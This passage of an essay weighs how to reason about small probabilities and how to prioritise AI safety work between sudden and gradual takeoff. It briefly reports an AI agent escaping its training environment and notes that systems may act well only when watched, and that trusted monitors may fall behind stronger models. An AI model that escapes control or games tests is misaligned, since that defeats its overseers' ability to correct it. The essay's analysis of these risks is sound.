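The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers a less arbitrary reason for having a cut-off. People have limited time and cannot calculate probabilities exactly, so any rule they follow must allow a margin of error. A rule that lets them ignore outcomes with zero probability should therefore also let them ignore outcomes with probabilities very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, which would let people ignore slightly more probable outcomes, and so on until they could ignore everything.

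A more practical objection is that the result depends on how people divide up the risk. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-2,000 chance of happening next year, which is above Buffon's threshold. The chance that it happens in any particular month is about one in 24,000, which is below it. Someone who considered the twelve months separately could ignore all of them, and so ignore the whole risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that theories with a cut-off cannot avoid this problem.

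One possible fix is to add up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one, and ignore only the extreme end of the range. That would stop anyone from dismissing a catastrophe by dividing it into months, each with a probability small enough to ignore. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any such precise rule either produces verdicts much like the fanatical ones or makes people's preferences circular, so that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

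### Every solution has a cost

Paradoxes like these are hard to avoid on any theory. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems a good trade. He then offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower, and continues making offers on the same pattern. After 50,000 trades, the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

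Every trade looked sensible, yet together they exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for comparing such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless if it recommends giving up any certain benefit for a tiny enough chance of a large enough one. Maximising expected value is reckless whenever there is no upper limit to how valuable an outcome can be.
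- A timid theory sometimes refuses a slightly lower probability of success, no matter how much bigger the prize becomes.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Timidity and recklessness both have strange results, though timidity may sound like the least troubling of these options. One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how much value an outcome can have. The worth of saving more people then depends on how close the world already is to the limit, and therefore on how many people led good lives in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, above every guaranteed finite one.

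Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse. He argues that people's discomfort with it is poor evidence against it, since their intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many participants thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Wilkinson considers it clearly foolish to ignore a 1% chance. He later defended one of his main arguments from critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

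These experiments are more relevant to takeoff than to a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ gamble, because the probabilities in dispute about takeoff are close to the ones that participants wrongly ignored. They do not show that people are wrong to resist the gamble.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead describes decision theory as a tool that breaks when the values are huge, and says people may set it aside when it leads to paradox. This view leaves a lot to judgement, but it is reasonable for the devil's last few thousand trades. It gives no reason to stop multiplying probabilities by values when the probability is 1.4%. Doctors and insurers use the same method without trouble for probabilities of about that size.

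### A 7% chance is not tiny

A 7% credence in a sudden takeoff is too high to ignore under any of the proposed thresholds. It is 700 times Buffon's figure, and the 1.4% chance of catastrophe is 140 times his figure. If the credence were only 1%, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.2%, still 20 times his figure.

Ignoring the risk from a sudden takeoff would require extreme confidence that one won't happen. If a sudden takeoff had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, its probability would have to be under 0.05% to bring the overall risk below 0.01%. A reader who started at 30% would have to be more than 99.8% sure that the argument against a sudden takeoff was sound, even if a sound argument would rule one out completely.

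*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues that probabilities this low can be reasonable. In large systems, many things may have to go wrong together, and the probability of that can quickly approach zero. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is about one in a million. This is a good reason not to treat 1% as the lowest reasonable credence. But the calculation works for coins because we know the tosses are independent. The conditions for an AI catastrophe may share a cause, such as a company in a hurry, and nobody knows exactly which conditions are necessary.

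According to one second-hand account, Hanson gives foom a chance of about 1% and thinks that is enough to make precautions reasonable. His published estimate, in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), is much less than 1%. But he has also said that foom is not impossible and that some people should work on it.

In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson considered the possibility that AI would arrive all at once, at an unpredictable time, after an average wait of two centuries. The chance of it arriving would then be half a percent each year. "Half-a-percent is pretty high, I guess we better do something," he said. He did not believe AI would arrive this way, and he thought people would know more later about how to control it.

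Hanson's general rule was that people should put effort into thinking about a future scenario roughly in proportion to its probability, with some extra for extreme consequences. He complained that people who think seriously about the future gave AI risk far too much attention. So even a well-known sceptic of foom disputes how much work it justifies, and when, but does not claim that its probability is small enough to ignore.

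### The chance that one contribution matters

The probability of a catastrophe can be fairly high while the probability that any one person prevents it is tiny. Suppose 1,000 researchers could remove a tenth of the 1.4% risk. Together they would lower the risk by 0.14 percentage points, and each researcher's equal share of that reduction would be about one in 700,000.

| Event or threshold | Probability |
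|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff (illustrative) | 1 in 14 |
| Catastrophe from a sudden takeoff (illustrative) | 1 in 70 |
| All 1,000 researchers together prevent it (illustrative) | 1 in 700 |
| Buffon's threshold | 1 in 10,000 |
| Condorcet's threshold | 1 in 144,768 |
| One researcher's share (illustrative) | 1 in 700,000 |
| Monton's threshold | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

Expected value still favours the work, because one researcher would save about 11,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. But someone who accepted Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold for individual choices could ignore that contribution entirely, and so could a donor whose grant pays for one researcher.

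Monton gives a reason to focus on the individual's chance, which is that people live only once and do not make nearly enough decisions for good and bad luck to average out when the chance of success is tiny. This weakens a common defence of maximising expected value, that it gives the best results in the long run. A researcher who cares about what they actually achieve may therefore prefer work that is likely to help someone.

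Wilkinson finds this more convincing when people are choosing for themselves than when they are trying to improve the world. Very many people's decisions affect how well the world goes, so it may be a good policy for all of them to maximise expected value. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that people should judge each decision as part of a larger series. Over such a series, all but the most risk-averse would want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

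Averaging works less well for AI, however. Malaria grants can succeed or fail separately, whereas work on AI takeover mostly aims to prevent a single event that may never happen. Even if all 1,000 researchers do excellent work, they will most likely prevent nothing, because a catastrophe probably wasn't going to happen anyway.

A better reason to consider the researchers together is that their contributions add up. If all 1,000 ignored their own share, they would lose a one-in-700 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is too large to ignore under any proposed threshold. The example of the twelve months raised the same problem.

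Wearing a seatbelt on a single trip is very unlikely to save your life, but the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that nobody thinks it fanatical. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees, but argues that this doesn't justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. The habit of wearing a seatbelt noticeably reduces a person's overall risk and takes almost no effort, while a career is a much bigger sacrifice.

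The joint figure is clearly the relevant one for a government or foundation deciding whether to fund the whole programme. An individual can reasonably give some weight to their own chance of success, but should not treat it as if nobody else were contributing. Adding up contributions helps only if the whole effort has a realistic chance of working. If all 1,000 researchers together had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe, the case for funding them would be much more like the case for positronium.

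### Weitzman, Nordhaus and fat tails

Economists had a related argument about climate change. Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the most extreme outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis, even if they are very unlikely. Whether they do depends on how quickly probability falls as outcomes get worse. If it falls slowly, the distribution has a fat tail.

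In this illustrative table, expected loss is the size of each loss multiplied by its probability.

| Size of loss | Probability, fat tail | Expected loss | Probability, thin tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

An analyst can leave out the worst cases in the thin tail and hardly change the total. In the fat tail, each row adds more to the total than the one above it, so the total grows without limit as the table continues.

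Weitzman thought climate change might have a fat tail because scientists have too little evidence to rule out extreme warming. He also assumed that losses grow without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions make the expected loss infinite, so society should in theory give up almost anything to reduce the danger. Weitzman did not recommend this, but concluded that the answer depends heavily on how analysts limit the worst case, and that they should be less confident in ordinary cost-benefit results.

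William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions. A society with the preferences Weitzman assumed would pay almost any amount to avoid a tiny chance of ruin from any source, including an asteroid, which real societies do not do. Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would require both very bad luck with the climate and governments that failed to respond as the damage became clear. A fat tail alone does not justify an expensive policy, because the policy must also make the worst outcomes less likely.

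Nordhaus's objection is strongest when the case for acting depends on an unlimited loss, as it does in some arguments about AI that count enormous numbers of future people. But the expected loss of 112 million lives counts only people alive today, so the worst possible loss is 8 billion lives. This estimate comes from multiplying a probability by a number of lives and does not need Weitzman's theorem. It does need a defensible probability, and some critics doubt that anyone has one.

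### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on these estimates. Insurers can use records of past car accidents, and astronomers can use well-tested theory to calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody has a record of similar AI catastrophes or a well-tested theory for predicting them. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which may look more scientific than it is because it is expressed as a number.

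The estimates vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. We won't soon be able to tell whose estimates are better. A commenter on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, notes that if no superintelligence appears in the next decade, someone who gave it a 2% chance and someone who gave it one in 50,000 can both say they were right.

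In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard complains more broadly that elaborate risk calculations look rigorous, even though people can use them to justify almost any policy.

These good reasons to distrust precise figures, including the 7% and 20% in the illustration, don't show that the risk is low. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who, according to *AI risks* (2023), had told readers not to worry. If astronomers saw a huge alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what was going to happen, but that uncertainty would not be reassuring.

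Uncertainty about a risk can raise the probability that a decision should use. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should act on the average, 5.05%, which is about half the higher estimate and about 50 times the lower one.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that make sense under many views of the risk. Alexander's point does not refute them, because they do not claim that ignorance makes AI safe. But a government that ignores estimates of the risk still has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and spending nothing is sensible only if the risk is very low or nothing useful can be done.

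Chappell argues for caution without relying on precise numbers. He argues that people will eventually build superintelligence unless something stops them, and that anyone reasonably uncertain should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. He thinks the danger deserves urgent research and precautions because nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long. He also cites the risk of gradual disempowerment.

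One commenter objects that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any particular decade is far below 1%, because there are so many decades it could arrive in. Chappell answers that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen extraordinary progress and in which many experts take the possibility seriously. This answer has since become stronger, as even Erdil puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at about 20%.

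The same commenter thinks that AI risk already gets plenty of attention, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist. Chappell says he knows too little about safety research to judge this. If the commenter is right, more money would achieve very little even if the risk were well above 1%.

### Costly and coercive measures

Chappell's conclusion doesn't settle which precautions to take, and the unreliability of the estimates matters more for that choice. Suppose that a research programme and a long compulsory halt to AI development would each remove a tenth of the risk. Suppose also that the downsides of the research would be as bad as losing 1,000 lives, and those of the halt as bad as losing a million, mainly because it would delay new medicines.

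If the chance of catastrophe is 1.4%, each measure saves about 11 million lives in expectation, and both are worthwhile. If the chance is only 0.01%, each saves about 80,000. The research is still clearly worthwhile, but the halt, which breaks even at 0.125%, does far more harm than good. Someone can therefore support the research with only a rough estimate of the risk, whereas the case for the halt depends on a probability that informed people dispute.

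Hanson also thinks advocates of a halt underestimate the harm it would do. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), a blog post collected in *Our Future*, he criticises the idea that any tiny risk of foom could justify large cuts in AI progress. He says this assumes that society would eventually make the same progress, only more slowly. He fears that regulation would mostly stop it, as he believes happened with nuclear power. Losing that progress permanently would be much worse than delaying it. But the damage from regulation is uncertain too, and people who object to speculative probabilities of catastrophe should examine estimates of that damage just as carefully.

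A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning a line of work, also owes them reasons, backed by evidence they can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the limits impose large burdens that fall much more heavily on some people than others. A foundation that spends its own money on research isn't restricting anyone's freedom, so it does not need to persuade everyone that the risk is 1.4%.

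People who build dangerous AI impose a risk on others who have not agreed to it. Governments already require reactor operators and drug companies to show that their reactors and drugs are reasonably safe before exposing the public to them. Similar requirements for AI, such as outside testing and reporting of serious incidents, would cost far less than halting AI development, and a government could justify them without claiming to know the probability of a sudden takeoff.

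## Should work still be aimed at sudden takeoff if it is unlikely?

Even for someone with only a 7% credence in a sudden takeoff, extra work on preparing for one may do more good than extra work on preparing for a gradual takeoff, if far fewer people would otherwise prepare for the sudden scenario.

### Why early work may matter more in a sudden takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued in 2014 that work aimed at sudden takeoff could be worthwhile even if it was unlikely, because a gradual takeoff would attract much more safety work later. They expected that in a gradual takeoff, AI safety would gain at least as much public support as work on climate change. This could lead to "perhaps hundreds of times" as much safety work as people had done before. Researchers would also know better what kind of AI they had to make safe, which could make their work several times more valuable. Some research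 has to happen in sequence, so a late rush is less efficient than an early start, but they thought the amount of extra work would probably outweigh this.

If takeoff were sudden, little of that help would arrive in time, so a year of research done today would be a much larger share of all the safety work ever done. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore recommended that safety researchers generally focus on sudden takeoff.

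### How much more good the work has to do

At a 7% credence in sudden takeoff, a gradual takeoff is about 13.3 times as likely (93 ÷ 7). To be the better choice, work that helps only in a sudden takeoff therefore has to do more than 13.3 times as much good there as the same amount of alternative work would do in a gradual takeoff.

Whether work should still be aimed at an unlikely sudden takeoff depends on how quickly the value of extra work falls as a field grows. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *The law of logarithmic returns* that in a field with many separate problems, the benefits grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, because people tend to solve the easier problems first. In the United States, for example, the number of approved drugs has risen at a fairly steady rate while the resources spent on developing them have grown exponentially.

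With logarithmic returns, each doubling of a field's size brings the same benefit. Going from 100 researchers to 200 achieves as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so one more researcher does 100 times as much good in the smaller field. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely in both kinds of takeoff and equally hard to prevent. If a gradual takeoff would have 100 times as much safety work as a sudden one, work aimed at sudden takeoff passes the test, doing about 7.5 times as much expected good as work aimed at gradual takeoff. If a gradual takeoff would have only five times as much safety work, work aimed at sudden takeoff fails the test, because it does less than 40% as much expected good as work aimed at gradual takeoff.

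The rule is less reliable for young fields, where returns may fall more slowly. Cotton-Barratt cites research by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors as a rough measure of progress. Their number grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. If AI safety is a new field, a hundredfold difference in total work makes each researcher only 10 times as valuable in a sudden takeoff, which is not enough at a 7% credence. The difference would have to be about 177-fold, so "hundreds of times" might be only just enough.

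### Risk and difficulty

A catastrophe may also be more likely, or harder to prevent, in one kind of takeoff than in the other. In the running illustration, the risk is 20% if takeoff is sudden and 5% if it is gradual. Work that removes a given share of the risk is then worth four times as much in a sudden takeoff. But the same effort might remove a much smaller share of the risk when takeoff is sudden, for example because people have no time to correct mistakes.

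If returns are logarithmic, multiplying the three factors gives the advantage of aiming work at a sudden takeoff, before adjusting for its lower probability. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Total work if gradual, compared with sudden | Risk if sudden, compared with gradual | Share of risk each unit removes if sudden, apart from crowding | Advantage | Above 13.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
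| 100 times | The same | The same | 100 | Yes |
| 5 times | The same | The same | 5 | No |
| 5 times | 4 times | The same | 20 | Yes |
| 100 times | 4 times | One tenth | 40 | Yes |
| 5 times | 4 times | One tenth | 2 | No |

Some people think the difference in risk is larger than fourfold. In a conversation summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10% without extra effort from people concerned about the long-term future. He put it at 70% if progress was discontinuous. On these figures, a discontinuity makes the risk at least seven times as high, so if every discontinuity led to a sudden takeoff, even a twofold difference in total work would be enough. But Shah was much less sure of the 70% than of his other estimates, because he found it hard to picture such a world.

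Preventing a catastrophe is also worth more if the world goes well afterwards. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares full automation of AI research by 2027 with full automation by 2035, when takeoff would probably be slower. Two researchers roughly estimated that, if AI did not take over, the future would be 30–50% more valuable in the later case, mainly because a few people would be less likely to seize power. If a similar adjustment applied to takeoff speed, it would favour work aimed at gradual takeoff, but only by a factor of 1.3–1.5, which is small next to a threshold of 13.3.

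### When the likelier scenario is the better bet

Early work may not fit the AI that people eventually build. In an essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, also from 2014, Ord thought that specific research could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much if done decades early. It could address the wrong danger or take the wrong approach. Other people might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it much easier. A poor fit is especially serious in a sudden takeoff, because researchers would have little time to adapt their earlier work.

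When Ord wrote, surveyed experts expected roughly human-level AI in about 25 to 35 years. Researchers can now study the kind of language model that companies are using to automate AI research. The discount should therefore be much smaller for a sudden takeoff in the next few years, though it could still be large for one in 2045.

A catastrophe could also be nearly impossible to prevent if takeoff is sudden. Suppose one strategy has a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe if takeoff is gradual and no chance if it is sudden, while another has a 5% chance either way. With a 93% chance of a gradual takeoff, the first strategy has a 46.5% chance of working and the second only 5%. The first is better as long as the chance of a sudden takeoff is below 90%.

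This is a good reason for a society that can pursue only one strategy to choose the first. It is less helpful to someone deciding which strategy to work on, because the percentages describe whole strategies, not what one more team would add. If companies will pursue the first strategy anyway, another team might raise its chance of success in a gradual takeoff from 50% to 50.1%, which adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the overall chance of success. If nobody is pursuing the second strategy and the same team could carry it out alone, the team would add about 2.7 points, assuming the two strategies succeed or fail independently and excluding cases in which the first succeeds anyway.

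Someone may still doubt that a single team could give people even a 5% chance in a sudden takeoff. If making AI safe takes 100,000 years of researchers' time and a sudden takeoff leaves room for only 5,000, one more year will not help. A reply under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay argues that this possibility should change the calculation only modestly, because nobody has robust evidence about how hard the problem is. Someone who considers a wide range of difficulties plausible should leave some chance that 5,000 years is nearly enough. Only someone confident that the problem is far too hard to solve in time should give up on sudden takeoff.

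### Finding what industry will leave undone

A gradual takeoff would bring more extra work to some problems than to others. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...* (2022), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that people who expect a gradual takeoff should look for the parts of the safety problem that industry will not solve by default. He describes this as a strange collaboration across time with a much larger group of future researchers, who will be responsible for powerful AI but may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead.

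Shlegeris had come to think that developers would use simple versions of several well-known safety proposals anyway. Developers who already use AI to answer questions will naturally use it to help check the answers of newer systems too. Having AI systems argue against each other is also a fairly obvious idea. Early work on these methods may therefore be useful mainly for showing what they can achieve and where they will fail.

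In a sudden takeoff, a researcher can mostly concentrate on technical problems, but in a gradual one, choosing a good project also requires predicting what other people will notice and when. If Shlegeris is right, safety researchers should be wary of improving methods that companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve.

The hundredfold difference is therefore only an average. Thousands of engineers may work on making AI follow instructions, because customers will pay for that, while very few work on keeping governments responsive to citizens whose labour they no longer need. A gradual takeoff might bring little more work on the second problem than a sudden takeoff would. The main argument for focusing on sudden takeoff would then not apply to that problem, and the higher probability of a gradual takeoff would be a strong reason to work on it now.

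### Is early safety work still scarce?

Far more people work on AI safety now than when Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote in 2014 or when Christiano published his case for gradual takeoff in 2018. The number working on it full-time grew from roughly 400 in 2022 to roughly 1,100 in 2025. Safety papers made up well under 1% of the papers accepted at the main machine-learning conferences in 2019 and about 8% in 2026.

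Laboratories also do a lot of safety work themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July. Even this small share is a lot of computing power because the total is very large.

Public attention to AI risk has also grown. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in September, after a researcher left Anthropic over the risk of human extinction and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Even if takeoff were sudden, the people who were worried in 2014 would no longer be working almost alone.

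This growth weakens the argument for focusing on sudden takeoff, because work done before takeoff helps in either scenario. Suppose a gradual takeoff would once have ended with 100 times as much safety work as a sudden one. If researchers now do ten times as much work before takeoff, and the eventual total in a gradual takeoff hasn't changed, the ratio falls to 10, below the threshold of 13.3. But the eventual total has probably grown too, so the true ratio could still be above the threshold.

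AI safety may be shorter of grantmakers than of money. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours warns that a shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new money for years. If a sudden takeoff happens in three years, money that takes five years to reach researchers will be of little use.

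This is one reason donors and researchers who agree about the odds might choose different work. Forethought draws a similar distinction about when AI research will be automated. It suggests that experienced people who can start at once should focus on scenarios where this happens early, while funders should focus on scenarios where it happens closer to 2035, which leave time to build organisations and train researchers.

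AI could also do much of the safety work itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which nine AI agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. In 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, they closed 97% of the performance gap they were asked to close. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

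If AI can do this for most safety problems, even a takeoff lasting a few months could include a great deal of safety research, and the difference between the two scenarios would shrink further. But the agents had a clear score to improve, and it is much harder to measure whether an AI is hiding its aims. People would also have to trust research done by the systems they were trying to make safe. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is particularly uncertain whether people could solve the alignment problem once AI fully automated its own development, because rare faults might compound from one generation to the next. Early work on checking AI-written safety research could therefore be especially valuable in a sudden takeoff.

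### Making a sudden takeoff less likely

Technical researchers may do well to ask what would help if a sudden takeoff happened, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord did not think every decision should assume one. People who choose an overall strategy can affect whether a sudden takeoff happens, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought such people should generally push towards a gradual one, because it would leave time for far more safety work.

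Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. Some people concerned about safety opposed it because such a system would be hard to understand and control, a serious drawback in a sudden takeoff. But that opacity might also make the AI worse at rapidly improving itself, which would make a sudden takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that neuromorphic AI might therefore be preferable overall. They also worried that warnings about the power of self-improving AI could encourage people to build it.

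In the running illustration, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if takeoff is sudden and 5% if it is gradual. Reducing the probability of a sudden takeoff from 7% to 6% would therefore lower the total risk by 0.15 percentage points. A research programme that removed a tenth of the risk from sudden takeoffs would do almost as much, lowering the total by 0.14 points.

The obvious way to make a sudden takeoff less likely is to slow the use of AI in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is giving AI systems a growing share of this work, and warns that fully self-improving AI could arrive before most institutions are ready. But slowing down would be hard to arrange. According to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, Anthropic thinks a meaningful slowdown would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under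 the same conditions. A pause by only one company would mainly change which company was ahead.

### Which measures help in which takeoff

Many measures are useful in both scenarios, though often in different forms.

| Measure | If takeoff is sudden | If takeoff is gradual | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Methods have to be ready and suit the systems that automate AI research | Researchers can test and revise methods, and work on what companies neglect | Both, but often through different projects |
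| Security against theft of AI models and against AI that escapes its operators' control | Has to be in place beforehand | Limits theft and misuse for years | Both |
| Outside evaluation | Helps if evaluators can see unreleased systems and act within days or weeks | Gives companies and regulators repeated chances to correct problems | Both, with more chances if gradual |
| Slowing AI-driven research | Could turn a sudden takeoff into a gradual one | Buys more time, but also delays benefits | Mainly sudden |
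| Preparing institutions, such as courts, regulators and income support | Emergency plans could help, but most reforms would come too late | Could help people keep influence as AI replaces their labour | Mainly gradual |

Outside evaluation aimed at a sudden takeoff would need to be continuous, with agreement in advance about which results would make a company stop. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that the public version left out, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Such access could reveal dangerous progress inside a laboratory before the public saw any sign of it. But METR's later study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, about as long as a three-month takeoff.

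Technical safety research also varies in how useful it would be in a sudden takeoff. Many plans for preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted systems to monitor stronger ones, help train them and protect important computers from attack. Forethought expects these plans to work less well if capability rises quickly, because the trusted systems would soon be far behind. Someone who wants to hedge against a sudden takeoff should therefore ask how large a gap in ability a method can tolerate.

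### What changes at 5%, 20% and 50%

A funder can also hedge by dividing researchers between the two scenarios. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 researchers today, each of whose work helps in only one scenario, and that another 5,000 would join during a gradual takeoff. If returns are logarithmic and the two scenarios are equally risky and difficult, the best plan is to give sudden takeoff a share of all 6,000 researchers equal to its probability. If that probability is 7%, the share is 420 people. They all have to come from today's 1,000, because the others would arrive too late, so 42% of today's researchers should prepare for sudden takeoff.

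The table shows how this division and the case for a slowdown change with the credence. In this illustration, the slowdown would turn half of sudden takeoffs into gradual ones.

| Credence in a sudden takeoff | Advantage needed to favour sudden-takeoff work | Today's researchers who should focus on it | Risk removed by the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times | 300 of 1,000 | 0.4 percentage points |
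| 20% | 4 times | All 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| 50% | Equal | All 1,000 | 3.75 points |

In practice the division should be less extreme, because much research helps in both scenarios and people are not equally suited to every project. But if a project would be ten times as valuable in a sudden takeoff as its alternative would be in a gradual one, it is a poor choice when the probability of a sudden takeoff is 5% and a good one when it is 20%. At 50%, even a twofold advantage is enough. A hundredfold advantage is enough at all three probabilities.

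Whether the slowdown is worthwhile also depends on the odds of sudden takeoff. If its side effects were as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, it would be worthwhile at odds of 20% or 50% but not at 5%.

The case for preparing institutions depends much less on the odds of a sudden takeoff. If these preparations help only in a gradual takeoff, raising the estimated probability of a sudden one from 5% to 50% reduces their expected value by a little under half, while the expected value of work that helps only in a sudden takeoff rises tenfold. Good security and outside evaluation are useful in both cases, so people who disagree about the odds can still agree to fund them.

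## Can planners wait for warning signs?

Someone who expects a gradual takeoff may prefer to spend little on AI risk now and act once the danger is easier to see. Hanson has recommended roughly this policy for years. It can work only if warning signs come early enough for people to respond.

### Hanson's case for waiting

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson agreed that AI would eventually deserve a lot of effort, but said that "probably now isn't the right time," partly because people who save their resources have more to work with later. His Overcoming Bias blog post *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022) adds that money invested now could pay for far more analysis in the future. At an illustrative return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $130 million in a century, but to only $1.16 million in three years, so this reason is strong only if AI is a long way off. In 2019 Hanson thought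 human-level AI was at least a century away, partly because experienced researchers reported slow progress on the problems they knew best.

People will also know more later about how AI systems work and how businesses use them. Hanson imagined asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have had little idea what to do, and founding a field to study these problems would have been absurd.

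Useful safety work usually starts from a particular design. Before building a nuclear plant, engineers need a specific design, not just an abstract description, so they can ask what would happen if a given strut broke or pipe burst and then change the plans.

Hanson also expects most problems to show up while they are small. People learned about car safety from crashes that each harmed only a few people. In the 2022 post, he gives the example of an AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it.

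Starting too soon can also do harm. Enthusiasts have said for 50 years that it is time to colonise space, and Hanson thinks the public has learned to ignore them. If people hear for decades that dangerous AI is about to arrive, they may also ignore the warnings when it does.

He made an exception for foom, since people could prepare for it only beforehand. He also didn't want everyone to stop, and thought 100 people, or even 10, might be enough to think in general terms about what could go wrong. He suggested setting up a tracking system so that everyone else would know when to start.

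### What events have overtaken

The estimate of a century has held up worst. Even Erdil, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, puts the chance of one before 2029 at about 20%. Hanson's argument about returns on savings is much weaker over such a short period.

Researchers also now have concrete systems to study. Hanson told his interviewers that he had no objection to designing safety methods for AI that resembled the neural networks of 2019 if such networks were likely to lead to human-level AI within 20 years, but he doubted that they were. That condition is much easier to accept now that companies use language models to do a growing share of their own research.

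Hanson's expectation that problems would appear while small has held up better. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of the closed environment in which the company was training it. People saw a failure and stopped to deal with it, much as Hanson would have predicted.

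Hanson's argument is good for faults that interrupt a service but much weaker for faults that a capable system has reason to hide. The taxi firm notices its problem because stranded passengers complain, but nobody complains about a system that behaves well in tests only because it detects that people are watching.

The tracking system Hanson had in mind could also warn late. He had been studying a database that rates about 800 kinds of American jobs by how automated they are, and had found little change in 20 years. These ratings might show AI transforming ordinary work, but they could stay flat while AI took over research inside a few companies. Hanson noted that the ratings track AI's actual effects, not its extreme possibilities.

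### How much warning is enough?

Waiting is sound only if a sign appears, people recognise it, and they decide what to do and do it before the danger arrives:

Time to recognise + time to decide + time to respond < time from sign to danger

Suppose a government needs three years to set up an inspectorate for AI laboratories, because it has to hire and train specialists. If the first clear sign comes one year before the danger, the inspectors will be ready two years late. If the sign comes five years before, the government has two years to spare if it starts at once. But if experts spend a year arguing about whether the sign is real, and the legislature takes another 18 months to pass a law, the inspectors will be ready six months late.

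| Time from sign to danger | Time to recognise and decide | Time to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | 3 years | 2 years late |
| 5 years | None | 3 years | 2 years to spare |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 3 years | 6 months late |
| 1 year | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months to spare |

In the last row, the government has already drafted the law and trained a small staff, so it can expand the inspectorate in six months. Some early spending on preparation like this makes it safer to delay the rest.

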